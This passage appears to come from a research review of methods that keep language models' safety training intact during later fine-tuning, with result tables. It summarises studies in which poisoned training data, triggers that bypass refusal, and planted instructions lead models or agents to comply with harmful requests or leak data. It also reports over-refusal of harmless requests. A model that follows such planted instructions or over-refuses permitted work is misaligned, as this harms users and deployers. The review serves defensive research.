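Storing the scores for output matching takes more space than storing text. Llama 3 scores about 128,000 possible tokens at every position, so at two bytes per score, a 200-token answer takes 51 MB and 500 such answers take about 26 GB. A developer can avoid storing the scores by keeping a frozen copy of the original model and recomputing them.

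Over-refusal also occurs without replay. SafeLoRA, a method that edits the weight changes after training, lowered Llama's harmful compliance from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised its refusals of harmless questions from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting didn't help Mistral at all.

### When the original model is already safe

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, used output matching a year earlier with much better results. They gave LLaMA2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it on a single task, adding safety examples equal to 5% of the task data. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered afterwards, averaged over three sets of requests.

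| Method | After maths | After judging film reviews | After coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| Matching internal features on the new task's data | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Output matching on stored safety examples | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Output matching probably did so well here because the teacher had just been safety-trained, whereas the original Mistral model in the later study was already unsafe. Task scores fell by at most about three points.

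The third method in the table stores no examples and instead keeps the model's internal features for the new task's examples close to what they were before fine-tuning. It failed when enough of the new data contradicted the safety training. The researchers mixed harmful requests, paired with harmful answers, into the maths data. When these made up 10% of the data, the method held harmful compliance to 2.7%, but at 20% it rose to 55.6%. With output matching on stored examples, harmful compliance stayed at 3.5%.

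Few safety examples were needed. With 10% of the maths data poisoned in this way, harmful compliance was 2.3% with 250 safety examples and 3.5% with 50. The larger drawback was over-refusal. In the same setting, models trained with output matching refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless requests across the three tasks, compared with at most 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues do not report the refusal rate before fine-tuning, so some of this over-refusal may have already been present.

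### Safety data that the model writes itself

Most developers don't publish the data they used for safety training, so a customer has nothing to replay. Generative replay offers a way round this, and a language model can serve as its own generator. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, proceed as follows:

1. Prompt the model to write requests on safety topics, then have it answer them.
2. Remove requests that are trivial, garbled, duplicated or off the topic.
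3. Have a separate safety classifier check the answers, and rewrite the unsafe ones as safe answers.
4. Fine-tune on a mixture in which these examples make up 10% and the customer's task 90%.

They tested this on five tasks, each learned separately. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the tasks and four sets of safety requests. AEGIS and BeaverTails are public safety datasets, mixed in at the same 10% share.

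| Model | No safety data | AEGIS | BeaverTails | Model's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

Public safety data sometimes worked worse than no safety data. Llama 3 was five times as likely to give a harmful answer with BeaverTails as without any safety data, which Fang and colleagues attribute to noisy examples. OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose developers released the original safety data. Replaying those data gave a harmful answer rate of 0.60%, about the same as replaying the model's own examples, but the rate started below 1%, which left little room for a difference.

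Nearly all of Llama 3's gain came from rewriting the hard cases, in which the model had answered its own request unsafely. Generative replay with the unedited data reduced harmful answers only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Dropping the hard cases lowered the rate to 4.99%, and rewriting them lowered it to 0.58%.

The hard cases are also rare. They usually make up less than 10% of the generated data, so a random draw would leave them with less than 1% of the training mixture. The researchers make half of the safety examples hard cases when there are enough of them, which raises their share of the mixture to 5%. They didn't test rewriting and oversampling separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

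When the replay share rose from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on one set of requests after maths training rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. This runs against the paper's theory, in which one of several terms in the bound on safety loss shrinks as the replay share grows. The researchers suggest that the extra data add noise. The hard cases may also have run out, so that most of the added examples were easy ones.

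The comparisons leave out over-refusal. In one of the hard cases, Llama 3 wrote a request for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel and agreed to help. The researchers give this as an example of a failure, but many novelists would disagree. A model that learns to refuse such requests will score as safer and may also be less useful. Task accuracy mostly fell by less than a point, but Mistral lost about nine points on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

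Developers also use generated replay to protect ordinary skills. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting a large open model with a mixture of its original training data and examples that the unmodified model generated. The report lists compromised safety as a possible effect of forgetting, but it names chat, instruction following and reasoning as the skills the generated examples target.

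### Surprising examples and stock refusals

Isele and Cosgun found that surprise was a poor rule for choosing what to store. *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result for language models that learned 15 text-classification tasks in turn. Storing the sequences to which the model gave the lowest probability led to an average final accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 69.1% for a reservoir.

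Much of that gain came from other changes. Unlike the reservoir, the method uses task boundaries and gives every task an equal share of the buffer. With 500 stored examples, a reservoir-style buffer reached 69.1%. Buffers updated after each task, with equal shares per task, reached 72.4% with random selection and 73.1% with surprise-based selection. Measuring surprise on only the answers, instead of the whole text, gave 61.2%, probably because a few surprising classes filled the buffer.

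None of these tasks involved safety. On safety tasks, the rule would probably have the same weakness as at the intersections, because a well-trained model finds its own refusals predictable. The hard cases in *GR-SAP* are usefully surprising because the model gets them wrong, but replaying them teaches the model something new instead of preserving what it already learned.

The wording of the stored refusals matters too. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with the same four words, "I cannot provide information". They compared training on a fixed refusal, on an unrelated fixed sentence and on answers written for each request. The model learned each fixed text almost perfectly within about 100 steps, which suggests that it was memorising a string rather than learning a reason to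 refuse.

After safety training, the researchers trained the models further on other data. Mistral's rate of harmful answers rose from 23.9% to 86.5% when the safety training had used fixed refusals, and from 10.5% to 70.1% when it had used answers written for each request. For Qwen2.5, the rates rose from 49.3% to 74.8% and from 28.8% to 58.7%, respectively. Both models ended up safer with the tailored answers, but mostly because they started out safer, and on Qwen2.5 the rise was slightly larger with those answers. Tailored answers are therefore worth storing, but they still need to be replayed.

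### Agents that use tools

No published study seems to have kept a tool-using agent's violations in a buffer, replayed them while the agent learned later tasks by reinforcement learning, and measured whether it stayed safe. Such a study is needed because training on new tasks can weaken safety. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning on agent tasks made models more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha et al., 2025), models trained by reinforcement learning to use a search tool still turned harmful requests into harmless searches, but not when a simple trigger made them search before they could refuse.

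Neither team used replay as the remedy. Hahm and colleagues begin the agent's responses with a short text that steers it towards refusing harmful requests. Yang and colleagues lower the reward when the model's internal activity moves in a direction they associate with harmful searches. Training this way on harmless data alone restored the original level of safety.

The closest work to violation replay is Yin, Li and Wang's *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026). They point out that an agent can end with a harmless-looking reply after it has already leaked data or followed an instruction planted by an attacker, so judging the final text is not enough. Their method, FATE, collects the agent's failed runs and has the same agent propose several repairs for each. A verifier then replays each repair from the same starting point when possible, and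 scores it for security, usefulness, over-refusal and valid use of tools. Only repairs that no other candidate beats on all counts can enter the replay buffer. The agent first learns to copy these repairs and then trains on them by reinforcement learning. It never copies the failed runs, because that would teach it to repeat them.

After two rounds, an agent based on Qwen3-8B followed planted instructions in 54.0% of attacks, down from 81.2%, and completed harmful requests 12.5% of the time, down from 71.9%. It also finished more of its legitimate tasks under attack (39.2%, up from 13.2%) and refused slightly less often. Without the verifier's second check, it followed planted instructions in 62.1% of attacks. Each round builds its buffer from the current agent's failures, so the method corrects new mistakes but is not designed to keep old ones in the buffer. Yin and colleagues did not follow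 the agent through later, unrelated tasks.

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replays violations in a way that would suit on-policy algorithms. As a model reasons its way to an answer, a second model checks for the point where the reasoning turns unsafe. The system cuts the text there and stores the beginning. Later it gives the model that beginning, lets it continue, and rewards it if the final answer is safe and doesn't refuse a harmless request. Because the model generates everything after the stored beginning afresh, the algorithm doesn't have to learn from outdated actions, unlike PPO when it trains on a stored fall.

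A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the buffer gave safe responses to 91.3% of one set of disguised harmful requests, compared with 70.5% for a model trained with the same reinforcement learning but no buffer. It answered 96.4% of harmless questions, compared with 95.2%. These models produced text and used no tools. The buffer is first-in-first-out so that its contents match the current model's mistakes. That helps a model improve on one task, but a long run of harmless failures would push the old ones out of the buffer.

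Other recent work reuses an agent's failures to teach ordinary skills. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels a failed run as a correct example of another goal it happened to achieve, and *SENTINEL* (2026) uses failed runs to write new practice tasks. *TSRL* (2026) measures forgetting in agents, but as lost performance on earlier tasks.

One result suggests that some agents may forget safety more slowly than chat models do. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used 144 simulated jobs that carry a risk, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. He trained four models to prefer safe runs, then to prefer helpful ones. Without replay, the models kept 84% of their safety gain after the second stage. Across all the training arrangements, though, safer models were less helpful, and training on both goals at once didn't avoid this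 trade-off.

Two features of the experiment probably helped the safety training to last. The second stage penalised the model for moving away from its safety-trained version, which works a little like output matching. The second stage also used the same set of risky jobs as the first, so the agent kept facing situations that called for caution. An agent whose later work contained no such situations might lose more of its safety training.
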